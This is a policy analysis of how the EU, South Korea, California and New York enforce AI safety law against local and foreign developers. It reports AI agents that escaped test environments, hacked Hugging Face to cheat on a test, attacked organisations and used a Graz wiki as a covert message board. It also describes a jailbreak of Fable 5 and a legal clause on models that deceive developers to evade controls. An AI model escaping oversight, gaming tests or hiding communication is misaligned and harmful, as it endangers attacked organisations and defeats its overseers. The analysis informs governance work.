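On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but it now expected providers to have appointed a representative, written their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, or found another way to comply.

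The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain their safety and security practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after its public release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions on the subject.

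The Commission did not name the recipients, and a spokesman said only that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). At least one European company must therefore have received a request, but the Commission has not said whether it was Mistral. The Asian recipients may be Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

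The best clue to which companies received the safety requests is how the Commission chose them. Virkkunen said that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Agence Europe, as Cornelißen recounts, reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the Code, while Meta had not, and X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta and the Chinese developers therefore seem more likely recipients than Mistral, although this is an inference from how the Commission chose.

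If the reports are right, the Commission began with the companies that had cooperated least. This is only weak evidence against the theory that regulators choose cooperative, nearby targets, because the theory concerns the labor-intensive part of enforcement, which comes after a company has refused to answer. A letter takes little staff time, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

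Formal requests also went to fewer of the companies that had signed up to the Code. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its first tool of choice for checking compliance. A company that talks to the AI Office may face as much scrutiny as one that receives a formal request, but a count of cases would not include it. Any developer can take part in these talks, but they suit companies with a Brussels office and a team of lawyers.

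### A breach that outsiders can count

Every comparison so far has had the same problem: nobody knows how many companies break the rules. The training-data summary could solve this, because providers must publish it and anyone can check whether they have. The requirement applies even to open-weight models under free licences, which the Act exempts from much of the other paperwork.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked which providers had published summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei and Moonshot had all recently released models, so by that count one of eight Chinese companies had complied.

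This estimate of b, the share of companies in breach, is rough. Tencent's licences exclude the EU for some of its models, so it may not owe summaries for those. A company may also have published a summary where the researchers did not look, or may have until 2027 to publish one because it put its model on the market early enough. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers break this rule much more often than American and European ones.

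The Commission wrote to companies because their summaries were missing, so a fair share of its letters probably went to Chinese companies. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a letter gets a second request and may then be fined. The next year or two should show whether the Commission treats Chinese companies the same way as European and American ones. If it fines European and American companies over missing summaries but lets the Chinese cases lapse, it will have created an enforcement asymmetry that outsiders can measure. If it fines the Chinese companies and collects nothing, it will be in the same position as Ofcom, which has fined 4chan without collecting the money.

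### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's most serious cases so far concern two Californian companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, to cheat on the test. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

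In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

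On 9 October the European Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on models that escape control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The office's questions covered security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

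Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. They are therefore the only recipients of any request that the Commission has acknowledged by name.

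This is the best evidence for the view that foreign developers face as much enforcement as local ones, or more. Both companies have a lot to lose in Europe, so the Commission can expect them to answer. But their models had broken into other organisations, so a regulator concerned only with harm would have chosen the same two companies, as would one biased against Americans. No European developer has reported a similar incident, so there is no local case to compare with theirs.

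OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence against themselves. If a model escaped during a test in Hangzhou and its developer kept quiet, the Commission might never find out, and so would send no letter. Disclosing incidents therefore raises p. Publicity doesn't fully explain which companies received requests, though. Borak lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose models were involved in hacking incidents over the summer, yet the October reports mention no request to Meta. It may have received one in August.

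### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers these incidents, which may decide the cases. Lawyers told the press in October that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, and both incidents happened during tests.

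The Commission could point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A duty that covers development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

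The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe when the model escaped, the test did not take place before release. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a new version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model as part of that model's life cycle. The argument that the exemption had ended would not apply to a model that had never been on sale.

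Another argument is that the Act's exemption does not apply because the agents reached the real world, and the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". This argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its model to leave the laboratory.

OpenAI's report about the wiki in Graz may count against it, because the duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55, and a company that thought its tests were outside the Act would not have needed to file one. OpenAI may have filed it out of caution or to honour the Code. The timing could also cause OpenAI trouble, because providers must report such incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web, as cited by Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it publicly,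 and the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

Where the damage occurred also matters. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the Union, and the Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. A wiki in Graz is clearly a European victim, though a small one. Hugging Face is harder to classify because it is an American company with an office in Paris.

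Mistral could rely on the exemption as OpenAI can, so a ruling in the companies' favour would show a gap in the Act's scope, not an enforcement asymmetry. Most of the protected companies would still be foreign, because developers test the most capable models mainly in the United States and China.

### When European firms face enforcement

The AI Office, which handles these cases, is small. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures in July, saying the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

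The compliance team's 34 people have 408 staff-months a year, almost the same as the office in the earlier worked example. If each of 30 written replies took half a staff-month to read and follow up, the letters would use 15 staff-months, less than 4% of the total. Two formal investigations at 40 staff-months each would use 80, or about a fifth, and the real ones would probably need more, since OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to contest every step. The AI Office therefore has enough staff to write to every company but could investigate perhaps ten a year at most.

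Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Stigler would have given the same advice, and because of where those providers are based, almost all the resulting cases would be against foreign companies. Touzet also expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

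Most European AI companies will face enforcement later and from a different regulator. They sell products built with AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and do not train frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that national authorities supervise most such products, while the AI Office supervises those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities. A year later, the Commission was still reminding them that enforcement depended on designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

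The strictest rules for such products have not taken effect either. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Until then, national authorities can enforce little besides the Act's bans and its rules on labelling AI content and telling people that they are talking to a machine.

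For at least 16 months, the Commission can fine a Californian model developer over its safety work, while no authority can fine a Munich company for an unsafe recruitment tool. AI Act cases in the autumn of 2027 will probably involve mostly American companies. The rules' start dates would explain most of that pattern, though some may take it as evidence that Brussels targets Americans. The claim that regulators prefer easy local cases will be better tested in 2028, when authorities in 27 countries will have many small domestic companies to inspect.

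### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year. Officials said that during the suspension they would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Fines are therefore unlikely before 2027, and there appears to have been no public action against a particular company under the Act.

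The Act's penalties would be mild even without the suspension. Its fine is small and applies to only three offences, and breaching the safety duties is not one of them. The science ministry would first have to order the developer to fix the breach, and could fine it only for refusing.

Korea's frontier safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. When the Act took effect, officials indicated that they knew of no model that met all the criteria, so there may have been no developer, Korean or foreign, to enforce these duties against.

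If the ministry's first fine is for failing to appoint a domestic agent, it will fall on a foreign company, because only foreign companies need one. Korean start-ups are the more likely targets for enforcement of the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which applies to thousands of companies and which an official can check by opening an app. Until the suspension ends, Korea's record supports neither view. The privacy regulator took the country's one well-known action against a foreign AI company, over DeepSeek's chatbot, under a different law.

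### California and New York

Most of the leading frontier developers are based in California, so the state offers the clearest chance to see how a regulator treats the most dangerous companies when they are local. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

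These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and then follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation.

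New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General will enforce the act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are established foreign developers in New York, since they are based in another state but have staff and customers in New York City.

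The four laws differ enormously in how much they could cost a company like Alphabet.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Alphabet's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 3%, or about $12 billion |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.00025% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.0007% |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 0.000005% |

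Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than 80 seconds, so a Californian penalty would hurt a developer mainly through the publicity and what came out in court. California can easily reach frontier developers, but its penalties are small for them. The European Commission can impose much larger penalties but has to get its evidence from farther away.

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. In February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, asked for action against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework.

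Regulators appear to have brought no cases against these easy targets, which weakens the claim that they pursue the firms they can reach. But the record is incomplete, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. OpenAI or Anthropic may have reported the summer's escapes to the state without the public knowing. The Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing anonymized summaries of the reports until 2027.

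It is also unclear whether those escapes had to be reported. SB 53 counts a model's loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which nobody has alleged here. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer did not design the test to bring out that behaviour. A hacking test in which the model cheats could fall under this clause, depending on what the model hid from its developer. California therefore faces a version of Europe's dispute over testing, though its statute at least addresses testing.

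Chinese companies are the difficult cases for California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes foreign companies, but its computing threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-seventeenth of that amount. If Moonshot's newer models are also below the threshold, SB 53's frontier developer rules do not apply to the company, and the difference in treatment comes from the law's scope.

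If a Chinese developer crossed the threshold, the Attorney General could sue it in California and probably win by default, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment. Unlike the Commission, the Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to order a model off the market, and the law does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative. An American company does not take on the developer's duties just by hosting the Chinese model for customers. SB 53 therefore sets the same rules for Anthropic and a Chinese developer of the same size, but in practice the state could collect a penalty only from Anthropic.

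### Federal pre-emption

The American laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from those states.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can override one by statute (pre-emption), and a court can block one if it finds a conflict with the Constitution or federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Democrats on a House committee were still asking a year later for opinions on whether Congress needed to create a national approach to AI, starting with financial services. Congress does not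 appear to have pre-empted either SB 53 or the RAISE Act since then.

The order may affect enforcement anyway. An Attorney General who brings the first case under SB 53 risks a federal lawsuit against the whole statute, which could cost the state far more than a $1 million penalty would bring in. The order gives American developers some protection from state regulators, just as the federal government's tariff threats protect them from foreign ones. Pre-emption would change much less for Chinese developers, because states could hardly enforce their laws against them even without it.

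### Which view the record supports

The clearest pattern is in Europe, where the Commission has used low-effort measures widely and is preparing resource-intensive ones against two companies that it can easily reach and that happen to be foreign. The other rows mostly cover rules that have not taken effect or cases where officials have not acted.

| Regulator | First targets | Type of developer | Outcome by 6 December 2026 | View it supports |
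|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, August | More than 30 unnamed companies in the US, Europe and Asia | Probably a mix of local and foreign | Requests sent, no fine known | Weakly against the claim that regulators avoid distant firms |
| European Commission, October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Established foreign | Replies under assessment, formal investigations in preparation | Foreign developers face as much enforcement or more |
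| EU national authorities, high-risk systems | None | Mostly local | Rules start in December 2027 | Neither yet |
| South Korea's science ministry | None known | Local and large foreign | Fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Neither yet |
| California's Attorney General | None known | Local | No penalty announced | Weakly against the claim that regulators pursue the firms they can reach |
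| New York's Attorney General | None | Established foreign | Law starts in January 2027 | Neither yet |

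## What uneven enforcement does to safety where frontier systems are built

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern models that engineers in California had already trained. Whether such enforcement makes frontier AI safer depends on whether it changes decisions in the developer's home state. Any changes could apply worldwide or only to the version sold in Europe. Enforcement could also drive European users to suppliers that no regulator supervises.

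### What a developer stands to lose worldwide

A developer decides once how thoroughly to test a model for dangerous abilities and how well to guard its weights against theft. It then sells the same model in many countries. Its legal incentive to do this work is the sum of the threats it faces in all of them:

p₁ × E₁ + p₂ × E₂ + … + pₙ × Eₙ

Here p is the chance that a country will sanction the developer for skipping the work, and E is the effective penalty in that country. A developer that cares only about sanctions does the work if this sum exceeds the cost of the work.

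Suppose an American developer could save €200 million by skipping tests that the EU, California and South Korea all require. The probabilities below are invented, and the penalties come from the earlier example and the statutory maximums.

| Regulator | Chance of a sanction (p) | Effective penalty (E) | p × E |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 20% | €600 million | €120 million |
| California's Attorney General | 50% | about €1 million | €0.5 million |
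| South Korea's science ministry | 50% | less than €20,000 | less than €10,000 |

The total is about €120.5 million, so the American developer skips the tests. The Commission could change that decision on its own by raising its chance of acting to 34%, which would bring the total to about €204.5 million. If it spent all its staff time on European start-ups instead, its term would be zero and the total would fall to about €0.5 million, however heavily it fined the start-ups.

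The sum is a good guide only to safety work that a developer can't divide by country, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. For a warning that only Europeans see, only the EU's term matters. The sum also leaves out customers, lawsuits and the developer's fear of an accident. These clearly matter, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws had passed.

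### When enforcement moves users abroad

Enforcing the law only against local firms can be worse for safety than not enforcing it at all if it causes displacement, meaning that users or developers move to less regulated suppliers or places. For example, local developers might supply 10% of a country's AI use and foreign developers 90%. If each percentage point of use carries 1 unit of risk for local models and 2 for foreign models, because the foreign models are more capable, the total risk is 10 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 190 units.

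The regulator now cuts the risk of local models by 30%, but the extra cost and delay push m percentage points of use to foreign suppliers. The total becomes

(10 − m) × 0.7 + (90 + m) × 2 = 187 + 1.3m

| Use that moves abroad | Risk from local models | Risk from foreign models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| None | 7 | 180 | 187 |
| 2.3 points | 5.4 | 184.6 | 190 |
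| 5 points | 3.5 | 190 | 193.5 |
| All 10 points | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If no use shifts to foreign models, the regulator gains 3 units. If more than about 2.3 percentage points of use shift, the country is less safe than before. Cutting the risk of foreign models by only 5% would have gained 9 units, three times the best result from local enforcement.

The threshold of 2.3 points is 23% of the local developers' customers, and few enforcement campaigns drive away that many. The harm also depends on the assumption that foreign models are riskier. If they carried 1 unit of risk per point, as local models did before enforcement, then at worst every customer would leave and the risk would return to its original level. A highly capable foreign model with good safeguards might be safer per use than a weaker local one with none.

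### Models withheld from Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on how companies respond to European enforcement. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, though the researchers inferred motives from public sources and call the attribution tentative. Shortages of computing power, missing language support and unfinished products explained nine others.

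The main obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. That is a weak test of the Act, because its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The gap between the EU and the UK is more informative because the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Enforcement thus seems to influence where a company sells a model, even when the laws are similar.

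Selling a model later in Europe does not make it safer. In 2024 Anthropic opened the web version of Claude 3 Opus to EU users 71 days after Americans got it, while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. The model had not changed in the meantime, and European software developers had been able to build on it since its first release. Withholding a foreign model reduces exposure in one country for a while but leaves the risk per use unchanged.

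These delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although some models went only to selected organisations. Apple, however, has held back its new AI version of Siri from European iPhones and iPads (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). It blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and says that regulators rejected every proposal it made. Because the dispute isn't about safety law, it shows only that a rich company will sometimes give up part of the European market rather than change a product.

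### Developers and users who switch

There is much less evidence that developers themselves move. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation became too strict. It has since opened European offices and signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Delays appear to have hurt German developers more than departures have. According to The Decoder, a scientific body that advises the German government found in its 2026 report that legal worries about the GDPR had held up German models by months, while American companies sold theirs freely in Europe despite training practices that broke the rules. This account of local developers being displaced is plausible, because a small German company has to satisfy its regulator before it has any revenue to pay a lawyer. But "freely" is an overstatement, since the same law often delayed American models too in the GovAI data,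 and Irish officials persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts for almost a year.

Germany's position also has causes that have little to do with law. The same report put Germany's computing capacity at the equivalent of 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 2% of the United States' capacity of about 1.4 million. That gap would remain even if the German regulator enforced nothing.

Users can switch models much faster than companies can relocate. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help with its defense, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight Chinese model, which succeeded, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA concludes that governments should not rush into new rules that weaken defenders. The developer had set the blocking safeguards itself,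 so enforcement did not cause the switch. Still, a law that made safeguards stricter would give users the same reason to switch, and skilled users would do so first.

Work that Ansari cites similarly finds that restricting open-weight models moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that when developers hold a product back, their restraint lasts only until someone else builds the same thing. In the 2026 *AI Index*, the best closed model led the best open one by just 3.3% on a popular ranking.

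This evidence supports the mechanism in the example but doesn't show how large the effect is. Whether total risk goes up or down depends on how many customers a local AI company loses when a regulator acts against it, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### Safety rules that spread

If a foreign developer meets Europe's rules by changing how it trains and tests every model, people elsewhere also benefit. The Code of Practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, seems most likely to have this effect.

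On paper, the Code's safety chapter covers much more than the version of a model sold in Europe. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the British safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the relevant parts. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must tell the AI Office how they have used the model to build and check other models, and outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months. The dangers they consider include a model's ability to automate AI research.

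A Californian company that keeps these promises changes its work at home, because it cannot assess a training run's risks only in Europe. It is hard to show that the Code caused the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already put thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies, and California's SB 53 now requires much of the same work. The Code may simply record what the leading developers were already doing. It could still make it harder for them to stop, since the Commission can ask a signatory why it dropped a test it had promised to run.

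Meta, by comparison, refused to sign and had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in the GovAI data, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. When a company can sell Europe a different product or none at all, European rules may do little for people elsewhere. The recent drop in delays is therefore mildly encouraging for spillover, because companies that launch one model everywhere on the same day have less opportunity to limit their best safety work to one region. However, the drop is just as consistent with rules that have not yet burdened companies much.

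Spillover to Chinese developers looks weak. Soares named no Chinese company among the Code's signatories, and few Chinese developers seem to have published a summary of their training data, which is one of the Act's least demanding requirements.

Governments can also copy a foreign law, which would create more regulators to enforce it. In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute expects this to have limited success. The AI Act leaves some malicious uses of AI to other European and national laws, so a country that copied only the Act would copy its gaps. The institute also warns that the AI Omnibus signals a narrowing of the Act and may damage the EU's reputation.

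Foreign governments can also get access to a model without a law. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it let the UK's AI Security Institute help test the safeguards. Britain has not passed a law on frontier AI, and according to Ritchie and colleagues, it lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. The EU has that power, but its cybersecurity agency was not testing Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, until September, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) and Cornelißen report. Technical skill and a good relationship apparently got Britain access sooner than the prospect of a fine did for the EU.

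### Work done before any sale

Most of the EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, but much of the danger may come earlier. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Developers also use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and help train the next generation. If such a model stole its own weights or sabotaged its successor, the harm would not depend on whether anyone in Europe could buy it.

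The July break-in at Hugging Face has made this a practical matter. According to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the attack. Andrš (2026) cites this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the law needs an update to cover technology still in testing.

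Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and offers a reading that would settle most of it:

- Research and testing before a company starts using a model internally falls outside the Act.
- Once staff use the model in their work, the Act applies, even if no customer ever does.
- An exemption remains for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

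Whether the exemption applies depends on what counts as scientific research, which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product development. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be exempt, but using a powerful model to speed up the training of its successor would not.

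Under the opposite reading, the Act would cover internally used systems in general but exempt those built on general-purpose models, which is awkward because it would apply to the weaker systems and leave out the most capable ones.

Even Pistillo's reading helps European regulators less with foreign developers than with local ones. The Act can cover companies that supply a system "for own use in the Union" and users located there. Mistral's engineers in Paris clearly qualify, but OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco do not unless the system's output reaches the Union or colleagues in a European office also use it. A strict reading of the Act could therefore burden internal research in Paris much more than in California. The Commission could not remove that difference by choosing different cases, because it would come from the law's scope.

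The thresholds that trigger duties have a related weakness. They are based on the computing power used in training, but Ansari notes that a model can make up for less training by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer. In his example, an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so only the first model would cross its threshold.

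AI safety law can cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its sale. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from that use. But Kwon and Casper (2026) compared frontier AI rules that governments enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that coverage of internal use varies widely, so some developers' home states have also left internal use uncovered.

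### Enforcement in a home state

In the earlier example, acting only against local developers could gain at most 3 units, because they accounted for a tenth of use and made the weaker models. In the home state of the leading developers, a regulator that acted only against local firms would still be acting on the riskiest systems.

Suppose local developers supply 90% of use in their home state at 2 units of risk per percentage point. Foreign rivals supply the other 10% at 3 units, because they are nearly as capable and have fewer safeguards. If enforcement cuts local risk by 30%, total risk falls by 54 units, from 210 to 156. If m points of use then move to the rivals, the total becomes 156 + 1.6m, so enforcement raises total risk only if more than 33.75 points move. That is 37.5% of the local developers' customers, compared with 23% in the first example, even though the rivals are now assumed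 to be more dangerous.

Other countries also gain, provided the developer makes the change to the model itself. In the first country, a 30% cut in the risk from foreign models would save 54 units, eighteen times what its own regulator could save by enforcing the law against local firms. That regulator might do more for its citizens by helping a Californian official build a case than by bringing its own case.

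So far, though, California threatens frontier developers with fines they would barely notice. The federal government has far more power over them, as it showed in June 2026.

### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to voluntarily let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

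Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. It made Fable 5 point out flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. On Friday 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order restricting who may receive a technology. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

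Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

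The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted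 the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments.

No foreign regulator could have done this. The US government acted three days after the release, needed neither a fine nor a court, and changed the product for users in every country. It also gained a say over models Anthropic had not yet built, which European officials have little power to regulate. In a developer's calculation, E for the home state is the value of selling the product anywhere. A 10% chance of a stoppage that costs €2 billion adds €200 million to the developer's expected loss, which alone is enough to make the American one in the first example run its tests. The risk seems to have influenced OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to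 vetted partners when the government asked.

It is less clear how much safer the episode made anyone. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability from Fable 5 that people could still get from a Chinese competitor. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which gives users a reason to switch to that competitor.

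The government invoked national security rather than a safety law, and on the day it lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A home state that uses such powers protects foreigners only when its interests match theirs. European customers lost access to the models without any say, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". GovAI concluded that US security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to frontier AI than regulation is.

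### The fear of losing the lead

American officials and companies often object that strict rules at home would let China take the lead in AI. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

The worry is serious for safety as well as for national pride. If home-state enforcement slows American developers enough, the most capable models may soon come from companies that neither Washington nor Brussels can compel. Users would switch to those models because they were better, and the 37.5% threshold in the example would no longer seem distant.

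In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy that follows from this fear the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it on its own terms. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes strategic sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules actually slow developers down, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

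Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Sacrificing safety for speed would therefore gain a lead of only months, while the missing safeguards might never be added. The gap was still small in March 2026, but this also supports the case for speed, because a lead of a few months is easy to lose.

The claim about speed rests on weaker evidence. Abiri reports that companies say good governance frameworks streamline their work, and that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental law, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. AI developers may respond differently. Companies near the SEC's strengthened regional offices cut their research spending,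 and private investment in AI was far larger in the United States than in China in 2025, when the United States had no federal AI safety law. The effect of regulation on a developer's speed probably depends on the specific rules.

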